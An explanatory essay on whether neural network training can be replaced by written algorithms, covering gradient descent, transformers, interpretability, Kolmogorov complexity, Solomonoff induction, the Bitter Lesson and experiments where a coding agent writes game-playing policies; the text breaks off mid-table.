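# Replacing training with a written algorithm, and deriving a neural network's behaviour from first principles

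## What training does and what replacing it could mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of multiplications, additions and other simple operations around those numbers. The weights and architecture together determine the network's output for each input. The number of weights ranges from one in a toy network to hundreds of billions or more in the largest language models. That is far too many for anyone to choose one at a time, so developers use training, an automatic search for weights that make the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward.

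In ordinary software, a programmer decides how to do the task and writes down the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts these hand-written instructions with the patterns that a model learns from data. According to the report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and pre-training, the first stage of training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Theory gives developers limited help with training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is emerging, but they concede that practitioners still rely on methods found largely by trial and error.

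It would be convenient to write down a trained network directly, or at least to calculate in advance what training will find. These goals include several different projects, and success at one is often little evidence that the others will succeed. Following a complete training run helps explain why.

### One weight and two data points

Take a network with one weight, whose output for the input $x$ is $wx$. The data are two points, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$: for the input 1 the output should be 2, and for the input 2 it should be 4. Training needs a single number for how badly a given $w$ does, the loss. Half the summed squared error is a common choice:

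$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right] = \tfrac{5}{2}(w-2)^2$$

The slope of this curve at $w$ is $5(w-2)$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1 the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1 \times 5(w-2)$$

| Step | $w$ | Loss | Slope | Change to $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | +1 |
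| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 | +0.125 |

Every step halves the remaining distance to 2, so $w$ approaches 2 but never reaches it. In this case, a direct formula gives 2 without any search. With a step size of 0.4, the weight alternates between 0 and 4 forever, and with a larger step size the jumps grow. A person has to choose the step size before the run starts. Such settings are called hyperparameters, and much of the trial and error in practice goes into choosing them.

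Large networks use the same rule with more weights. Software calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once, usually on a sample of the data, and most developers use a refinement of the plain rule, such as Adam. Simon and colleagues list what defines a training run: the architecture, the data, the objective that the loss measures, and the learning rule with its starting weights and hyperparameters. An experimenter can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step. The result is still hard to foresee because millions of weights affect one another's slopes, and how they do so depends on the structure of the data. Nobody has a simple description of that structure for natural images or text. The loss is also no longer a single bowl with one lowest point, so the starting weights, which are usually random, can affect where the search ends.

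### The parts of a transformer

Most leading models use the transformer architecture. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for it, including the version used in GPT-style language models, which is the relevant one here.

Text is first split into tokens, which are mostly words or common fragments such as "ing" and "pre". For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This gives one vector per position, and the layers then process these vectors one layer after another.

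A layer reads the vector at a position, computes something, and adds the result to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers pass information. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

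There are two kinds of layer, and in GPT-style models they alternate. Attention is a weighted lookup over earlier positions. The current position produces a query vector $q$. Each position $t$ up to and including the current one offers a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the lookup returns:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

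Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose there are three positions with scaled match scores of 3, 0 and 0. The weights $\alpha_t$ are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output is mostly the first position's value, with a little of the other two. If the first score were 10 instead of 3, the first position would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, which is close to an exact lookup. Each attention layer in a transformer runs several such lookups, called heads, in parallel.

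The other kind of layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (for instance, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A layer normalisation usually comes before each layer. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by trained amounts. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range, but it causes problems when a stored quantity needs to keep its exact size.

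Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, because normalisation and the per-position layers treat each position separately. The data-flow analysis in *Sightline* (2026) relies on this. Hybrid models are an exception, since they swap some attention layers for another type that also moves information along the sequence. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention, can only guess the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

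A final matrix turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. During pre-training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

### A trained network is already an algorithm

The phrase "replace training with an algorithm" is slightly misleading, because training and the trained network are both algorithms. Both are short, not counting the weights. Phuong and Hutter fit a GPT-style transformer, its training procedure and its use into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) does the same in 200 lines of plain Python. But almost nothing in those lines is about English grammar or arithmetic. The same code does different tasks depending on its weights.

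Chris Olah, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, compares the weights to a compiled binary, the unreadable file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he likens the architecture to the processor and the intermediate vectors to the program's memory. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he adds that programmers write source code to meet a goal and then compile it into a binary, whereas training goes straight from the objective to the weights without producing any source code.

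A trained network, then, differs from a written program in how people obtained it, how long it is, and whether a person can read it and reason about it. These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. People have built transformers that add ten-digit numbers with ten weights or fewer, choosing the values without gradient descent. Such a network is short and untrained, but most readers who saw only its weights would not guess that it adds. A compiled operating system is enormous, but Olah points out that reverse engineers often make sense of programs of that size.

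Readability matters most here because nobody can check what an image classifier or a language model does on every possible input. A programmer who understands a program's source code doesn't need to, because that finite text describes what the program does on all of its inputs. Olah hopes that weights, which are also a finite description, could serve the same purpose. This depends on splitting the network's internal state into parts that make sense separately, as a program's memory splits into variables. He notes that many individual neurons are hard to understand this way because they respond to several unrelated things.

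### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that training is unnecessary, or that a network's behaviour can be derived from first principles, may mean any of the following five claims, all of which are true of the one-weight network.

1. A person can write a program that does the job, with no network in it. Here the program is "double the input".
2. A person, or another program, can set the network's weights without training. Here that means setting $w = 2$.
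3. Someone can predict the outcome of training without running it. The step rule implies that after $t$ steps $w = 2 - 2(\tfrac{1}{2})^t$, so ten steps will give about 1.998.
4. Someone can extract the algorithm from the network afterwards. A reader who finds a weight of 1.998 and knows the architecture can see that the network doubles its input, with a small shortfall.
5. Someone can prove a guarantee, a statement that the network meets an exact requirement on every input in a stated set (or with a stated probability). For every $x$ between −100 and 100, the network with ten steps of training gives an answer within 0.2 of $2x$.

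These differ on larger tasks, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. The program is easy to write. It starts at the right, adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, passes the carry to the left, and repeats. Proving that this works for every pair takes one argument about a single column, applied ten times. Setting weights by hand also works, as the tiny networks above show.

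Predicting the result of training is less advanced. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that can do these sums. Several entrants found by experiment that accuracy jumped at around 800 weights. Others later changed the design and trained networks with as few as 62. If someone could have calculated what training would find, much of this experimentation would have been unnecessary.

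Extracting the learned algorithm has gone better for addition, though the algorithm may not be the one a person would have written. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that learned to add from examples. The network splits the sum into a separate stream for each digit and runs the streams in parallel, using different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

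A high test score guarantees much less than it seems to. AdderBoard checks each entry on 10,000 random pairs plus 10 edge cases, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-weight network that passed all 10,010. There are $10^{20}$ possible pairs. A network that gets one pair in a million wrong fails on $10^{14}$ of them, and still has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests. Errors may also cluster in cases that random tests rarely include. A carry that starts in the last column and runs through all the others, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, occurs in fewer than one random pair in a billion, which is presumably why the contest includes edge cases.

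For shorter numbers brute force settles the matter. Five-digit addition has 10 billion distinct questions, as *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) notes. A machine that tried a million a second would get through them in under three hours. If every answer were right, that would be a complete guarantee about a network that nobody understood. (At the same speed the ten-digit version would take about three million years.)

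An algorithm can also be easy to read but wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers whose design is restricted so that researchers can convert the trained model into ordinary Python code. One such program correctly counted seven occurrences of an item but could not give the answer, because seven was not among its available labels. Being able to read the code made this fault easy to explain.

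Recognising a cat in a photograph is almost the opposite of addition, because networks learn to do it from examples but the function is hard to write down. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats given the pixel values, and they say that the difficulty of expressing such functions is why people invented deep learning. Setting the weights by hand is similarly hard, since whoever chose them would have to know what each part of the network should detect.

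Prediction did poorly on addition, but it is somewhat useful here. Researchers have found simple laws for how a network's average error falls as it gets more data or more weights, and can use them to forecast a larger run from smaller ones. These laws are mostly curves fitted to measurements. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet calculate their exponents from first principles across realistic settings. Even a perfect forecast of the error rate would not show whether the network detects features such as ears or whiskers.

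Extracting an algorithm from a trained network yields only pieces, which are far from a program that could run in the network's place. In an image network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes and the later ones to whole objects, and Olah cites single neurons in one vision network, InceptionV1, that detect curves or cars. Some narrow properties can be guaranteed, for example that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Nobody can yet prove that a network identifies cats correctly, because the proof would need an exact statement of which grids of pixels show a cat, which nobody has.

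## What a specification of a learned task would have to contain

A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, precisely enough for a machine to check. Nobody has one for recognising cats. The specification for sorting a list of numbers has two conditions: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Neither condition describes a method, and many different sorting programs satisfy both.

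People often offer something else in place of a specification. A set of examples fixes the right outputs for a few inputs and leaves all other inputs open. The two data points in the one-weight example, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, fit the rule $2x$, but they also fit $2x + (x-1)(x-2)$, which gives 8 instead of 6 for the input 3. (The network could only learn $2x$ because its architecture ruled out the alternative.)

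A loss function ranks networks, but it usually doesn't specify how low the loss must be for a network to be acceptable. After three steps the one-weight network had a loss of 0.156, and the formula doesn't specify whether that is low enough. A description in ordinary language covers every input, but imprecisely. For example, "Put these names in alphabetical order" doesn't specify whether "de Souza" belongs under D or S. Some networks can turn such a description into weights for another network, but their makers had to train them first.

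### Three kinds of task

How far a specification helps depends on the task.

| Task | Exact test of an answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, addition | Short and quick to run | Little, since people know good methods |
| Factoring a large number, finding a proof | Short and quick to run | Finding an answer that passes |
| Labelling photographs, predicting the next word | None known, apart from human judgement or recorded data | Stating what counts as right |

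Factoring has as short a specification as addition: the factors must be whole numbers greater than 1, and their product must be the given number. But nobody has published a fast method for finding the factors of very large numbers on ordinary computers. Turing (1950) gives a small example of the same difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It is easy to check that 81 qualifies, because $(8+1)^2 = 81$, but the condition doesn't show how to find it. The obvious approach is to try the numbers in turn, which is easy with 151 candidates but infeasible with the possible factors of a 600-digit number.

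A quick test is useful for training even when nobody knows a method. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's description of training as a search through the space of programs, with gradient descent as the search method. On this view, a task suits training if the system can easily attempt it many times and get a score each time. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's summary that traditional software automates what people can specify, while trained software automates what they can verify. It also warns that verification might be harder than training. That seems right for many practical tasks, where the available check, like AdderBoard's 10,010 test sums, is weaker than a specification.

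For photographs the only answer key is what people say they see. Next-word prediction is worse in one respect, because a single document doesn't contain the right answer either. The network has to output probabilities, and the document shows only which token came next on one occasion. Nobody has an independent source for the correct probabilities. The data therefore do two jobs at once: they are the material the network learns from, and they are also the nearest thing to a statement of the task. (A requirement such as "cause no harm" has the same problem, and checking it would also take a model of the world in which the harm might occur.)

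### The argument from incompressibility

It is tempting to conclude that nobody could ever write a program for tasks like these. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The function depends on a very large number of independent facts.
2. Any program that computes the function must contain those facts in some form.
3. People cannot write them all down.

If all three hold, people cannot write the program, and some automatic process such as training has to put the facts in.

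Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise meaning to "a large number of independent facts". It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $l(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U$ is a fixed universal computer, which can run any program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives 32 repetitions of "01" as an example of a simple string, since its description is much shorter than its 64 characters. Changing the computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's.

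Most strings have no short description. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than 10 bits. No general procedure can compute $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Compressing the string gives an upper limit on $K$, but failing to compress it doesn't prove that no shorter program exists. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives the example of Rule 30, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The middle cell produces a chaotic-looking sequence, yet a program of about 75 bits outputs its first 500 terms.

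#### How many facts does the function depend on?

Some knowledge is hard to compress. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that specifying an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if all one knows is that it falls within a 500-year span ($2^9 = 512$). The year cannot be deduced from other facts.

Several groups have measured how much of this kind of information a network can hold. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one method, which uses invented biographies with randomly chosen details. Each person's details carry about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A network that gives the right details a probability of 1 has stored all 47.6 bits, while one that can only guess has stored none. Dividing the total bits stored for all the people by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

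*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used this method and found that models store about 2 bits per parameter when training repeats each fact 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, the figure is about 1 bit, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

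In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so everything the networks retained had to be memorised. The networks memorised an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with weights stored in 16 bits and 3.8 with weights stored in 32, so doubling the precision added little. Results vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0, as a lower limit, for a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. A range of 1 to 4 bits per parameter seems a reasonable rule of thumb.

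These figures show how much a network can store, which is different from how much a task requires. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have memorised most of that text. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorised until they reached capacity and then increasingly relied on general patterns.

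A network's complexity can also be lower than its number of weights. Suppose a short script uses a fixed random seed to generate addition problems and set a million starting weights, then trains the network on the problems. If the arithmetic runs identically each time, rerunning the script reproduces every trained weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of those weights is then at most the length of the script plus any software it relies on, however random the weights look.

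Li's main experiment, which is closer to the question, tests models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 models of known size, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If better engineering could compress facts, newer models should do better than older ones of the same size, but Li found no detectable improvement over time in 100 models with known release dates. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months. These results fit the view that skills can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts can't. However, the paper is a single-author preprint, and the evidence is indirect, since a score indicates a model's size only to within a factor of about three.

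So the first premise is well supported for recalling facts, but mostly a guess for recognising cats. Recognising cats may depend on many unrelated visual regularities, or on regularities that mostly follow from a few principles nobody has found. The failure to find a short program doesn't settle this, as Rule 30 illustrates.

#### Must the program contain the facts?

The second premise is nearly true by definition. If a program answers a million independent questions correctly, it can print all the answers from the list of questions. The program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the answers given the questions. Moving the facts to a database doesn't avoid this, because the database is then part of the system.

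However, a program can also receive facts while it runs. A random string of a million bits, repeated forever, takes about a million bits to describe, but a very short program that looks for repetition will predict it perfectly after seeing enough of it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that such examples exist at every level of complexity. He also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. This is because, for any predictor $p$, one can construct a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what $p$ predicts. $p$ gets every bit of this sequence wrong, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than $p$, since a program for it needs only a copy of $p$ and an instruction to flip its answers.

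The second premise should therefore be that a program must either contain the facts or take them in as it runs. Taking them in is learning, which the argument was meant to show is necessary. A short program can learn far more than it contains, though it cannot learn everything.

#### Could people write them down?

Turing quantified the third premise in 1950. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about $10^9$ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could write that much in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. The 14 billion bits that might fit in a 7-billion-weight model would take them more than 600 years.

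This argument isn't very persuasive for facts, because volunteers have written an encyclopedia of comparable size, and most of the facts in a language model come from text that people wrote. It is much stronger for knowledge that people use but cannot state. Hiring more programmers doesn't help if none of them can explain how they tell a dog from a cat. Even with every fact in a database, someone would still have to write the program that interprets a question and selects the relevant facts.

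Another objection is that a task may need very little of what a network stores. Addition is the clearest case, because networks with ten weights or fewer can do it. A program that sorts customer complaints does not need the founding years of universities. Li mentions that a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. If so, that score requires at most a tenth as many weights as the older model had.

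I think this objection defeats the general argument in the case of narrow tasks. But a tenth of 70 billion is still 7 billion, and nobody knows how much further the number can fall.

The objection also doesn't apply to next-word prediction itself, because the text to be predicted is full of facts. Predicting the word after "the university opened in" requires knowing the year.

### Two short specifications of a learner

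A program can take in facts as it runs, so one could specify a learner and let it acquire the skill from data. Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Leonid Levin in 1973 each found a way to specify such a learner in a few lines, with almost no assumptions about what there is to learn.

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by consulting every program that could have produced it so far. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of coin flips. A particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so the probability that the output begins with $x$ is

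$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is then $M(x0)/M(x)$. Suppose that after 01010101 only two programs fit, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 20 bits that continues with 1. The shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight, so the prediction is 0 with a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the next symbol turns out to be 1, the shorter program drops out and the other takes over.

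Hutter notes that the predictions of universal induction converge rapidly to the truth on any sequence that a program can generate. From this, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it is a sound general account of inductive reasoning. But nobody can run it, because it sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing more output, and no general test can identify them.

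A better method would not avoid this problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff induction*. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never converges on it.

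Sterkenburg argues that approximating $M$ does not avoid the problem. Running more programs for longer brings the estimate closer to the true value, but a user has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the same proof applies. An approximation may still predict well on many sequences, but it loses the universal guarantee that made $M$ attractive. The formula also does not specify which universal computer to use, and for a given sequence, two choices can yield probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

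Levin search, unlike Solomonoff induction, is computable. It looks for a program whose output passes a test, and gives each program of length $l$ a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version for an ordinary computer. The search starts with a small budget of $t$ steps, runs every program of up to $\log_2 t$ bits for at most $t \cdot 2^{-l}$ steps, and checks the outputs. It then doubles $t$ and repeats. If some program $p$ of length $l(p)$ solves the problem in $T$ steps, the search finds a solution within roughly $2^{l(p)} \times T$ steps, up to a constant factor.

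The factor $2^{l(p)}$ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call Levin search optimal up to a constant. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) notes that the constant may be huge. It doubles with each extra bit of program, and reaches about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ for a program of 200 bits, or 25 characters. A computer running $10^{18}$ steps a second would take around $5 \times 10^{34}$ years to run that many steps. Levin search also needs a fast test of each answer, so it suits factoring much better than labelling photographs, where the only test is a stock of labelled examples.

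Building in knowledge about the solution shortens the search, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Silva considers searches that learn about a candidate program only through a score, and proves that under certain conditions each bit of built-in structure at most halves the number of candidates left to try. Search is hardest when many parts of the program must change together before the score changes, as with a combination lock that gives no feedback until every wheel is right. Silva's own system avoids some of this searching by inferring parts of the program directly from the data. It found generating programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, but the shortcut can miss solutions that a full search would eventually reach.

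Silva adds that a problem is easier than the worst case when the score has a usable slope towards the answer. This is probably the main reason gradient descent is practical and Levin search isn't. Changing one weight slightly changes the loss slightly, so each step can improve millions of weights at once. But gradient descent isn't guaranteed in general to find the right program, even when a short one exists.

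### Specifying the learner instead of the skill

Turing responded to his fifty-year estimate by looking for something smaller to write. He suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain has little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". Present-day language models roughly follow this plan. Karpathy's 200-line microgpt is such a learner, and its opening comment, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), describes the file as "the complete algorithm". His larger project, nanochat, covers a whole ChatGPT-style system in about 8,000 lines. According to Willison's *nanochat*, four hours of rented computing time, costing about $100, is enough to train a model that can hold a basic conversation.

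A person can read 8,000 lines of code, check them for mistakes, and reuse them for another language or subject by changing the data. The argument from incompressibility also does not apply, because the code gets its facts from outside.

Karpathy lists a dataset of documents and a training loop among the contents of microgpt. Without the documents, or without running the loop, the weights stay random and the program can do nothing useful. The written program therefore still depends on the learning step it was meant to replace, which is a long computation on a large body of data.

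Turing also argued that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive at most one bit of information from each one. At that rate, 14 billion bits would take at least 14 billion rewards or punishments. He concluded that the machine would need other channels, such as instructions in a language. Pre-training on text avoids this bottleneck because each token can carry several bits.

He also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This is because the program specifies how the machine learns, not the skill it acquires. A careful reader can confirm that microgpt carries out gradient descent correctly and still not know whether the resulting network can add.

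## Programs written in place of trained networks

For decades, many AI researchers tried to write programs that performed a skill directly, instead of programs that learned it. Expert systems were built from if-then rules, which engineers collected by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford project of the 1970s, used roughly 500 rules to advise doctors on blood infections. From 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON grew from under 1,000 rules to more than 10,000 by the end of the decade, and the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year.

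Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was a far more ambitious attempt to write down common sense. After more than thirty years it held about 25 million facts and rules. It had some commercial uses but never came close to the general understanding Lenat wanted.

Rules worked for some narrow jobs. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) attributes their decline to the effort of maintaining them. A rule that fixes one case breaks another, someone adds an exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything.

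Hand-written code lasted longer in chess. A chess program has a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. For years Stockfish, the leading open-source program, used an evaluation that volunteers wrote and tuned by hand, with terms for matters such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, added a neural network of about 10 million weights, small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its developers said it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation in February 2024, but the search is still written code.

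### The Bitter Lesson

Stockfish's change fits a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, had described the year before. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. His argument has four historical premises:

1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
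4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation, for search or for learning.

Sutton attributes this to computation becoming exponentially cheaper. He argues that, over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that rely on their authors' knowledge. He concludes that researchers should give machines only general methods for finding knowledge. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, which is close to the incompressibility argument.

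His evidence comes from four fields. A program using deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs combining search with learning from self-play did the same in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

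Sutton's chess example counts against reading "The Bitter Lesson" as a case for training. He notes that learning played little part in the 1997 program that beat the world champion, so a written program won with a lot of computing power. Sutton objects to people entering knowledge by hand, and a search through written programs would be one of the general methods he recommends.

Four fields are also a small sample, and Sutton chose them knowing how they had turned out. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning, and what people should do about the rest. XCON shows that a company with a narrow problem may care more about the second premise than the third. Sutton concedes that even in vision, modern networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

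Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the gains of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from combining a neural network with classical symbolic code, not from scaling. Stockfish, which combines a written search with a trained evaluation, shows how well such a combination can work. But Claude Code also runs on a very large trained model, so its success can't show that scaling was unimportant.

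### Weng's experiments

Weng proposes keeping the rules but having them maintained by a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. He maintains EnvPool, a library of simulated environments, and wanted automatic players for testing it. Running a neural network for every test took too much computation, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, to write the players as ordinary code. Such a player, called a policy, takes in the state of the game and returns an action.

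Weng first asked only for a Breakout strategy, and the result was mediocre. He then asked for a whole working loop, in which the agent tests the controls, writes a policy, plays full games, logs the scores, examines replays, edits the code, and checks that old abilities still work. He calls this heuristic learning.

In Breakout the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent found the ball and paddle by their colours, then worked out which of the game's 128 bytes of memory tracked their positions. Its policy predicts where the ball will come down:

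$$x_{\text{land}} = \text{reflect}\left(x + v_x \cdot \frac{y_{\text{paddle}} - y}{v_y}\right)$$

Suppose the ball is 40 pixels above the paddle and moves 4 pixels down and 3 pixels right per step. It will reach the paddle's height in ten steps, 30 pixels to the right of where it started. The function "reflect" folds the path back if it would cross a side wall.

The first version scored 99, and removing one of its aiming offsets raised the score to 387. Three further revisions raised it to the maximum of 864.

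| Score before | What was going wrong | Revision | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no bricks | After a long spell without points, aim off-centre to change the ball's path | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | For those balls, aim 3 steps ahead instead of 6 | 839 |
| 839 | Late in the game, aiming off-centre pulled the paddle away from the ball | Reduce the offset as the ball gets close, and correct for a small lag in the paddle | 864 |

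At a score of 387, the policy was already returning the ball reliably, so better aim would not have helped. The agent found the ball's repeating path by inspecting the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. After 1,024 steps without a reward, its fix shifts the target by 12 pixels one way, then 12 the other way, then 6 each way in turn. The last revision reduces this shift over the final eight steps of the ball's approach, so a 12-pixel shift becomes 6 with four steps to go.

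The finished policy scored 864 in all three test games. The agent then replaced the memory readings with detectors that used only the screen image, and this version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns against describing this as mastering the game from images in 14,504 steps, because the agent had already worked out the strategy using the memory readings.

#### Walking robots

The second set of experiments used simulated robots, including Ant, which has four legs and eight motorised joints. The agent's first policy for Ant was a rhythmic gait, in which each joint follows a repeating wave, and it scored 2,291. Steering feedback and more complex waves raised the score to 3,162. The agent then added planning, so that at each step the policy tests dozens of small changes to its next few movements in a physics simulation, carries out the first movement of the best plan, and plans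 again. The final policy averaged 6,005.5 over five runs, with a best of 6,146. A similar design for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,836.7. Weng places both scores in the range of common results from deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network as the policy.

That comparison favours the written policies, because they use a physics model while acting and a standard trained policy doesn't. For each real step, one version simulated 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 steps in total. A five-run test of that version added only 5,000 steps to Weng's log, so the log evidently leaves out the simulated steps.

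#### All 57 Atari games

Weng's broadest test covered a standard set of 57 Atari games. He ran the agent on each game three times with access to the game's memory and three times with screen images only, 342 runs in total. The agent received the same instructions each time and no human hints. A normalised score of 1 equals the human baseline.

After about a million steps of play, the median score was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory access, well above the early results of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. By 9.7 million steps the medians were 0.81 and 0.59, but two PPO implementations had reached 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million. With the better input type chosen for each game, the agent's final median was 0.83, between the two PPO results of 0.80 and 0.98. Counting only the best of the six runs on each game, a generous measure, raises it to 1.18. The written policies therefore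 became competent sooner than PPO but did not end up better. PPO was much stronger on several games, including Atlantis and Road Runner.

These comparisons count steps of play. They leave out the computation the agent used to read logs and write code, as Weng acknowledges.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long routes and few rewards, one run scored 400 points by playing back a fixed sequence of 86 compound moves. The run was essentially open-loop, meaning the program did not adjust its moves to what happened on the screen. Weng takes this as a sign that such games need a different kind of program, with stored plans and ways to recover from mistakes. He also cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with plain Python code and no neural network.

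### Tests by other groups

A year earlier, Kuang, Rong and colleagues had tried a similar method on three Atari games in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025). An older language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised Python policies over 20 rounds. The table gives the scores and the time each method took. DQN is another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Game | Written program | DQN | PPO | Human |
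|---|---|---|---|---|
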